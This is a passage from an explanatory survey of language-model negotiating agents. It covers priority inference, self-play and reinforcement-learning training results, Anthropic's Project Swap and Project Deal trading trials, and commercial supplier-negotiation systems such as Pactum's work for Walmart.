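Hua and colleagues left the search for a fair division to the language model. *GENEGO*, a system presented at ICML in 2026, adds more structure around the model. It keeps a ledger of every offer the agent has made or agreed to, estimates the order of the partner's priorities, and follows a tit-for-tat rule that keeps the agent above its walk-away point. Tit-for-tat generally means answering a concession with a concession and firmness with firmness. Zhu and colleagues tested a scaffold that also keeps a record of offers, but the language model has to update that record itself.

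To estimate priorities, *GENEGO* compares issues two at a time, judging from the dialogue which of the two the partner seems to want more. It combines these judgments with a Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that turns many paired comparisons into one ranking. The method gives each issue a positive strength, so that:

Chance that issue A ranks above issue B = strength of A ÷ (strength of A + strength of B)

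Suppose an agent makes 15 judgments about each pair of three goods. It ranks food above water in 10, water above firewood in 10, and food above firewood in 12. Strengths of 4 for food, 2 for water and 1 for firewood reproduce these results exactly. For example, the predicted chance that food ranks above water is 4 ÷ (4 + 2), or two thirds. The estimated order is therefore food, water, firewood, even though the agent ranked water above food in a third of its judgments about the two.

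*GENEGO* also uses the bootstrap to estimate how reliable its ranking is. If food came first and firewood last in nearly every random sample of the 45 judgments, an agent that itself valued firewood more could safely offer food in exchange for firewood. If the order varied from sample to sample, the agent would do better to ask another question before giving anything up.

The method correctly identified the partner's exact order of preference on 82% of turns and the top priority on 97%. It got the order right 94% of the time when its confidence was high and 14% when it was low.

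*GENEGO* averaged 22.0 points per negotiation, compared with 19.1 for a strong single-prompt agent, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The average counts only the agent's own points, so it doesn't show whether the agent found trades that also helped its partner, claimed more of the same surplus, or reached agreement more often.

The comparison also does not isolate the effect of inferring priorities, because the full system includes the ledger and the tit-for-tat rule. Inference alone may not have been enough, since the agents tested by Cosentino and colleagues had the other side's priorities in the prompt and still gave value away. A template that made those agents ask for something in return did not bring deals closer to the frontier. A rule outside the model might do better because it can block a concession that gets nothing in return, whereas a template is only an instruction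 to avoid one.

Computation during the talks can also help an agent adapt to a partner it meets repeatedly. *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* describes a method that builds a model of the opponent from earlier negotiations and uses it to simulate the opponent's reply to several candidate moves. Like the ledger and the ranking in *GENEGO*, the method leaves the language model unchanged.

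### Training against a copy

In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) had GPT-3.5 play the hats-and-balls game 500 times against a copy of itself, then trained it to imitate the dialogues in which a player scored above average. They repeated this for up to ten rounds.

They ran the procedure with three goals, which differ only in how much an agent cares about the other side's points:

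Reward = own points + λ × the other side's points

With λ = 1 the agents are fully cooperative, because both want the highest total. With λ = 0 each cares only about its own points, as in the original game. With λ = −1 each wants to beat the other by as much as possible.

Under the original goal, the model's average score rose from 0.4 to 5.8 against a copy of itself and from 0.8 to 4.9 against people. Under the cooperative goal, where the score is the joint total, it rose from 0.7 to 12.1 with a copy and from 4.6 to a peak of 11.6 with people. The next table shows the share of games that ended in a deal and the share that ended in a deal on the Pareto frontier, before training and after ten rounds.

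| Goal and partner | Deals, before / after | Deals on the frontier, as a share of all games, before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Own points, with a copy | 6.8% / 96.4% | 2.2% / 46.0% |
| Own points, with people | 13.3% / 76.5% | 8.9% / 49.0% |
| Joint points, with a copy | 6.8% / 91.0% | 5.8% / 89.6% |
| Joint points, with people | 32.7% / 64.0% | 16.3% / 38.0% |

The model trained on its own points did not learn to get better deals. Against a copy of itself, it averaged about 6 points per deal both before and after training (its average score divided by the deal rate). With people, its scores rose over the rounds of training, but the trend disappeared when Liao and colleagues counted only completed deals. Training mostly taught GPT-3.5 to stop inventing items and proposing something other than what it had just agreed to, which it had often done before. A single round of training on 300 successful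 games between people had nearly the same effect, raising its score against a copy to 5.3.

The cooperative goal did improve the deals themselves. Between two trained copies, 98% of deals were on the frontier, compared with 48% under the original goal. Cooperative agents often told each other exactly what each item was worth to them, which an agent that seeks only its own points has reason to hide. But only 59% of their deals were on the frontier when they negotiated with people, who had not learned the copies' particular way of exchanging information.

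Under the competitive goal, the model got better at agreeing with its copies, but in preliminary tests it routinely failed to agree with people. It also didn't improve against GPT-4 over the rounds of training. Liao and colleagues call this overfitting, meaning the model had learned habits that worked only with its copies. However, the impasses did no harm, because no deal in a strictly competitive game can leave both sides better off.

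### Reinforcement learning with one price and with several terms

Liao and colleagues' method trains a model only to imitate its own better games. Reinforcement learning, which Lewis and colleagues used on their 2017 networks, can also make bad moves less likely.

When price is the only issue, such training can affect only whether the parties trade and how they split the surplus. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) trained two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 to haggle over one item. Imitating example negotiations roughly doubled the models' share of the surplus but lowered their deal rate. Reinforcement learning then restored the deal rate but lost some of the extra share. Bergemann and colleagues blame the reward, which did not distinguish walking away from a bad price from accepting one.

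A trained agent can also learn to enlarge the surplus when it negotiates over packages of terms. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* trained a small Qwen3 model separately on six tasks. On a scale from 0 to 1, its score rose from 0.583 to 0.656 in the hats-and-balls game, from 0.476 to 0.503 in the campsite game and from 0.479 to 0.594 in talks over a five-issue job contract. After training, its scores were close to those of GPT-5.1, a much larger model.

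The gains were far larger in the two tasks where price was the only issue. The score rose from 0.318 to 0.583 in one and from 0.174 to 0.838 in the other. The buyers learned to open low, and the share of their first offers below their target price rose from 3% to 78%. As with *GENEGO*, all these scores measure only the agent's own result, so they can't be used to tell whether it found better trades on the job contract.

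Tabacof and Joglekar (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, separated the trained agent's gain from the other side's loss. They trained four sizes of Google's Gemma 4 as sellers negotiating contracts with seven to ten terms. The two sides had directly opposed interests on some terms, such as price, while on others each had its own preferred option. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini played the buyers. The seller's reward was its own payoff, from 0 for its worst possible contract to 1 for its best, or −0.3 if the talks failed.

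They varied the learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the model. They then tested every seller in the same 1,152 negotiations against Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra, neither of which was used in training. The table shows how payoffs changed in the negotiations where the seller reached a deal both before and after training. Model sizes are in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. An asterisk marks a change in the joint payoff that could easily be due to chance.

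| Seller | Learning rate | Seller's payoff | Buyer's payoff | Joint payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 billion | Standard | +0.025 | −0.013 | +0.011* |
| 4.5 billion | Standard | +0.024 | 0.000 | +0.024 |
| 12 billion | Standard | +0.065 | −0.057 | +0.008* |
| 31 billion | Standard | +0.078 | −0.072 | +0.005* |
| 2.3 billion | Triple | +0.034 | −0.011 | +0.023 |
| 4.5 billion | Triple | +0.088 | −0.055 | +0.033 |
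| 12 billion | Triple | +0.077 | −0.042 | +0.035 |
| 31 billion | Triple | +0.080 | −0.039 | +0.042 |
| 2.3 billion | Tenfold | +0.105 | −0.105 | 0.000* |

The two largest sellers took about nine tenths of their gain from the buyer at the standard rate, but only about half at the triple rate, where the rest was new value. The 31-billion seller gained almost the same amount at both rates, so the difference would not have shown in its own score. The difference was substantial for the buyers, who lost 0.072 at the standard rate and 0.039 at the triple rate.

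The two largest sellers learned more about claiming value than about trading. At both rates, 75% to 81% of their gain came from the directly opposed terms. This is unsurprising because the reward ignored the buyer's payoff. A reward that included it, like Liao and colleagues' cooperative goal, might teach an agent to look harder for trades, but also to give away more of its client's share.

At the triple rate, the two largest sellers also learned to open with a nearly complete package. The 12-billion seller named at least one term in its first message in 77% of negotiations, up from 2%, and the 31-billion seller in almost all of them, up from 26%. Those messages contained more than six terms on average. The opening packages would have been worth about 0.75 to the seller, about 0.13 more than the final deals.

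This looks like anchoring on a whole package instead of a price. But a detailed opening cannot be the only source of the gains, because the 4.5-billion seller gained the most of the four at the triple rate and opened with terms in only 21% of its negotiations. Tabacof and Joglekar did not try sellers with a fixed opening, which would be needed to test the opening's effect.

The larger sellers' gains came from better terms rather than more deals. For the 31-billion seller at the standard rate, the average score rose by 0.078 over all negotiations, and by the same amount over those that ended in a deal both before and after training. The smallest seller at the standard rate improved its terms by 0.025 but its overall score by only 0.001, so it must have lost some deals.

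Tabacof and Joglekar trained each seller only once, so some differences between rates or sizes may be due to chance. The two smaller models also have a different internal design from the two larger ones, so it is hard to tell whether size explains the differences between the two pairs.

The 12-billion-parameter seller scored 0.525 before training and 0.601 after it, compared with 0.515 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 0.504 for GPT-5.6-Terra in the same role. A company with a small budget could therefore start from a cheap model without losing much in this task, at least when nobody has a good alternative to a deal.

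The sellers had no such alternative, because a failed negotiation left them worse off than the worst possible contract. Training of this kind gives an agent no incentive to learn when to walk away. If a company used the agent to sell goods that cost money to make, the agent might accept a loss-making contract unless a separate rule prevented this.

### Partners and tasks outside the training

All the gains in Tabacof and Joglekar's experiment were against unfamiliar buyers, which is good evidence that the sellers had not just memorised how to beat their training partners. However, the choice of test partner mattered more for one seller, the 2.3-billion-parameter model trained at the tenfold rate. Its overall score improved by 0.050, but it did far better against GPT-5.6-Terra, a relative of the training buyers, than against Claude Sonnet 5. The gap was 0.175, compared with 0.032 to 0.079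 for the other sellers of that size.

The seller's messages had also deteriorated. In 92% of its turns, fragments of the code for recording offers appeared in the text the buyer read. Testing the seller only against OpenAI's models would have made it look better than it was.

The gains carried over less readily to a new subject. Tabacof and Joglekar left a used-car sale out of the training, and only two of the eight sellers trained at the standard or triple rate did clearly better in that sale than their untrained versions. Each seller negotiated over the car only 128 times, so the test could have missed modest gains.

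*From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* tested each trained model on all six tasks and found that gains carried over between tasks with a similar structure. Training on a broad multi-issue task helped with nearly all the others, while skills from the most unusual tasks did not carry over at all. Training one small model on the tasks in a suitable order raised its average to 0.627, level with GPT-4.1 at 0.625.

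They also trained models to write down, before each move, what they thought the other side wanted and what it would do next. Accurate predictions of the next move were associated with better results, but accurate guesses about preferences were not. This fits the results of Cosentino and colleagues' car-sale experiment.

*Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that a trained model with 30 billion parameters kept its advantage against stronger opponents it had not met before and against hostile ones. The measure was again the surplus the agent extracted for itself.

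Tests against unfamiliar opponents don't show how a trained agent would do against opponents that adapt. Tabacof and Joglekar's buyers were fixed models with no reward of their own, and they lost value to most of the trained sellers. A losing company could train its own buyer in response, for example to ignore a detailed opening package. Tabacof and Joglekar did not test this, so their results measure only the advantage a seller has before buyers respond.

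## Trials in which agents trade for real people

In nearly all the experiments so far, the researchers decided what each outcome was worth and wrote it into the agent's prompt. An agent acting for a real person must instead work out what the person wants, usually from a conversation. If it gets this wrong, it can bargain well and still agree to a deal the person doesn't want.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) describes a trial in which agents traded books for people. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, asked employees in six offices to each bring in a book they wanted to give away. Each employee chatted with Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read. A Claude agent then represented each person on an open trading floor, where it pitched their book, haggled with other people's agents and agreed on swaps. The goal was for everyone to get a summer read they would enjoy.

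The participants also ranked ten books by interest, so that Anthropic could check how well each agent understood its person. The agents put two books in the same order as their people did in 61% of pairs, or about 27 of the 45 pairs for a typical agent. An agent that guessed would get 22 or 23 right.

Anthropic calls this result surprisingly good for such a short conversation, though it is only about a fifth of the way from guessing to perfect agreement. Perfect agreement is too high a standard, because people who rank books they haven't read are guessing too, and might order them differently a week later. A useful comparison would be how well a colleague does after the same five minutes.

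A book swap, like package bargaining, can benefit both sides because people value things differently. Each reader gives up the book they like less. But a swap has no other terms to adjust. If one reader would love the other's book but its owner would slightly prefer to keep it, they have no deal, whereas in a package the first reader could add a second book or some money.

### Trading well for the wrong goal

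Anthropic found that the agents did well once trading began. The market fell short mainly because the agents lacked information about the people they represented, and less because of how they traded. A hypothetical market with three readers shows how these two causes differ.

| Reader | Brings | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Thriller | History | Thriller | Novel |
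| Ben | History | Novel | History | Thriller |
| Cleo | Novel | Thriller | Novel | History |

No two of these readers can make a swap that both want, because one of them would always end up with their last choice. All three can get their first choice if Ana takes Ben's book, Ben takes Cleo's and Cleo takes Ana's.

Economists find such exchanges with a standard procedure called top trading cycles. Ekici and Yenmez (2026), in *Minimally rational reallocation of objects*, trace it to a 1974 paper by Shapley and Scarf, who credited it to David Gale. Each person points to the owner of their favourite remaining object. Wherever the pointing forms a closed loop, the people in the loop trade and leave. The rest repeat this until nobody remains.

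Nobody ends up with an object they like less than their own, and nobody can gain by misstating their preferences. Ekici and Yenmez also require, roughly, that no two people miss a swap that would benefit both. They prove that if the number of people in a trading loop is capped, no procedure can meet even weak versions of the requirements on individuals and pairs while giving people no reason to misstate their preferences. Agents that haggle only in pairs work under such a cap, so they may miss trades that need three or more people, even if every agent knows exactly what its person wants.

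Suppose now that Cleo mentions in her chat that she has just read two histories. Her agent concludes that she would like the history most, then the novel, then the thriller, but she is tired of history. Her agent and Ben's then make a swap that appears to suit both Cleo and Ben. Ben gets the novel, Cleo gets the history, and Ana keeps her thriller.

If a first choice is worth 2 points, a second choice 1 and a last choice 0, the readers started with a total of 3 points and could have reached 6. After the swap they still have 3, because Ben gained 1 point and Cleo lost 1. Yet the agents made the best trade available according to the rankings they had. An experiment that scored them on those rankings would report 100% efficiency, although efficiency was zero by the readers' own rankings.

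The shortfall has two parts, both measured by what the people themselves want:

Loss from missing information = best total possible − total from the best trades on the agents' rankings

Loss from poor trading = total from the best trades on the agents' rankings − total reached

In the example, the first loss is 3 points and the second is 0, so one more question in the chat might have helped Cleo, but better bargaining would not have.

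Small errors about individuals add up in a trade, because both agents must be right for both people to benefit. Suppose each agent judges a proposed swap correctly 61% of the time, their errors are unrelated, and each person was equally likely beforehand to prefer either book. If both agents favour the swap, it helps both people in 37% of cases (0.61 × 0.61) and leaves at least one worse off in the other 63%. This estimate is probably too pessimistic for a real market, where an agent can look for books that suit its person especially well and should make fewer mistakes about those than about two books the person likes almost equally.

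Learning a client's taste in books is also harder than the inference tasks in most laboratory games. *GENEGO* usually identified its partner's exact order of preference, but that order covered only a few assigned priorities, whereas a client may have no settled order of preference until someone asks.

What a person wants also depends on what they already have. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an earlier trial in which an agent bought the person it represented the exact snowboard he already owned. The agent had judged his taste correctly, but he had no use for a second one. Agents in that trial did not check purchases with anyone, and a single message asking for approval would probably have prevented this one.

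### Stronger models and tougher instructions

In December 2025, Anthropic ran Project Deal, a market for second-hand goods in which agents bargained mainly over price. Claude interviewed 69 employees in the San Francisco office for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each employee's agent had $100 to spend. The agents posted listings and haggled on the company's messaging system, and agreed on 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. The employees then met and exchanged the goods.

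Anthropic also ran three simulated versions of the same market. In two of the four versions, including the original, each person had an even chance of being represented by Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time, or Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. On average, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and bought it for $2.45 less. These differences are substantial given the median price of $12.

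The price gaps only moved money from one colleague to another. Opus also completed about two more deals per person than Haiku. Those extra deals may have created value if the goods went to people who wanted them more, but this cannot be determined from prices alone.

People with the weaker agent did not seem to notice their disadvantage. Participants rated the fairness of deals by Opus at 4.05 and deals by Haiku at 4.06, on a scale from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). However, the average can be near 4 even when individual deals are unfair, because ratings of deals that favour the buyer and deals that favour the seller may cancel out.

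In the Project Deal survey, participants saw their results from all four versions. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, argues that they could not have noticed because they saw only the deal they got and not the one they might have got, which is usually true of delegation but was not true here. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. They did not know which model had produced which results, and chance could easily explain the split.

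People therefore cannot always tell which agent was weaker by comparing results. The participants were ranking whole bundles of purchases and sales, and someone who got a more appealing item from Haiku may reasonably not have minded paying a few dollars more. With only 28 people, the survey could also have missed a real preference for the stronger model.

Some participants asked for an aggressive agent and others for a friendly one, but Anthropic found no clear effect of aggressive instructions on sales or prices. Sellers with aggressive agents got about $6 more per item, mostly because they had named higher asking prices in their interviews. Buyers with aggressive agents did not pay less. Participants chose their own instructions, so those who wanted an aggressive agent may have differed in other ways, such as in what they were selling.

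In Project Swap, Anthropic made a more controlled comparison by re-running every trading floor dozens of times with different models and agent instructions. The model again affected an agent's negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did.

These results are consistent with the experiments in which prompts had large effects, because whether the model or the instructions matter more depends on how much each one varies. In Project Deal, Anthropic compared its strongest model with its smallest, while many of the instructions concerned only manner. Liang and Xu's prompts changed how much each side stood to lose by waiting, and the division of the profit changed accordingly. In Vaccaro and colleagues' competition, every agent ran on the same model, so only the prompts could make a difference.

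In both trials, Anthropic studied its own models and its own staff. Project Deal's participants were volunteers trading with colleagues for small amounts, so they may have been more forgiving than customers would be. One told Claude it was important to seem nice and not like a haggler. Every agent in both markets was also a Claude model. The results therefore can't show how these agents would do against another company's agents or against someone trying to exploit them.

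### Negotiations with suppliers

Companies negotiate supplier contracts with several terms, and some have handed part of this work to software. According to Fortune (2021), clients of one vendor, Pactum, work with its human negotiation experts to answer questions about the terms they want on price, delivery, payment dates and quality guarantees. The answers set the software's targets. This process takes far more work than a five-minute chat, but a company can reuse the answers across many contracts, and it can often put a price on each term, which a reader choosing a novel cannot do.

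Walmart has some of the most detailed published results. ProcureCon Supply Chain quotes figures from the *Harvard Business Review* for a pilot with 100 of the retailer's minor suppliers, which provided things like fleet services and shopping carts. A chatbot reached agreement with 64% of them, compared with a target of 20%, in an average of 11 days. Walmart saved an average of 1.5% on negotiated spending and gained an average of 35 extra days to pay.

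Those figures cover only Walmart's side, so they can't show whether the chatbot found integrative trades. A longer payment period can even reduce the joint surplus. If a supplier borrows at 12% a year and a large retailer at 5%, waiting another 35 days for payment on a $100,000 invoice costs the supplier about $1,150 and saves the retailer about $480, a joint loss of about $670. A 1.5% discount then moves another $1,500 from the supplier to the retailer without changing their joint loss.

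The suppliers may have received something that made up for this, such as a longer contract or larger orders. Some may also have accepted worse terms for fear of losing a large customer. The 64% is also hard to interpret, because the 20% target is not a record of what human buyers had achieved, and nobody can tell how many of the failed talks were harmful without knowing what the suppliers would have accepted.

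It is also uncertain how much of the commercial evidence concerns language models. Walmart was using Pactum's software by April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out, so the early results from that software are weak evidence about today's agents.

The MIT Center for Transportation & Logistics' *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* describes several other companies' systems. Maersk's system got better prices after more rounds of negotiation with the same supplier, and a human expert approves the final agreement. Vodafone and Deutsche Telekom used partly autonomous systems for maintenance and operations contracts, and Vodafone reportedly saved a significant amount while keeping service quality high. Walmart lets its system settle, within set limits, replenishment terms for frequently bought, low-margin goods without human approval.

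A statistical program could produce any of these results by choosing the offers, with or without a language model to write the messages. We can't credit a language model with Maersk's better prices or Vodafone's savings without knowing which part of the system chose the terms.

Pactum's software now runs at a much larger scale. Procurement Magazine (2026) reports that Walmart uses its AI agents widely to negotiate payment terms and price discounts. Pactum claims more than 50 large corporate customers and $55 billion of spending under management, which is the value of the purchases, not the savings. Pactum also reports that Honeywell has run over 2,500 autonomous negotiations and improved its payment terms by 10%, though the new terms are presumably better for Honeywell than for its suppliers.

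Pactum's fees also give it a reason to prefer some outcomes to others. Fortune reported in 2021 that a client paid a licence fee of $120,000 a year, plus its choice of two further charges. One was $600 to $6,500 for each successful negotiation, which rewarded Pactum for reaching agreement. The other was 25% of the client's first-year gains, minus the licence fee, so Pactum earned extra only if those gains exceeded $480,000. Neither charge directly rewarded Pactum for a trade that also helped the supplier.

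Pactum also advertises that 90% of suppliers called it the easiest negotiation they had ever had. Suppliers may well value a quick and polite process, but ease is a poor guide to the quality of the terms. Participants in Project Deal rated their deals as equally fair whichever model had negotiated them, although the weaker model had cost the people it represented money.
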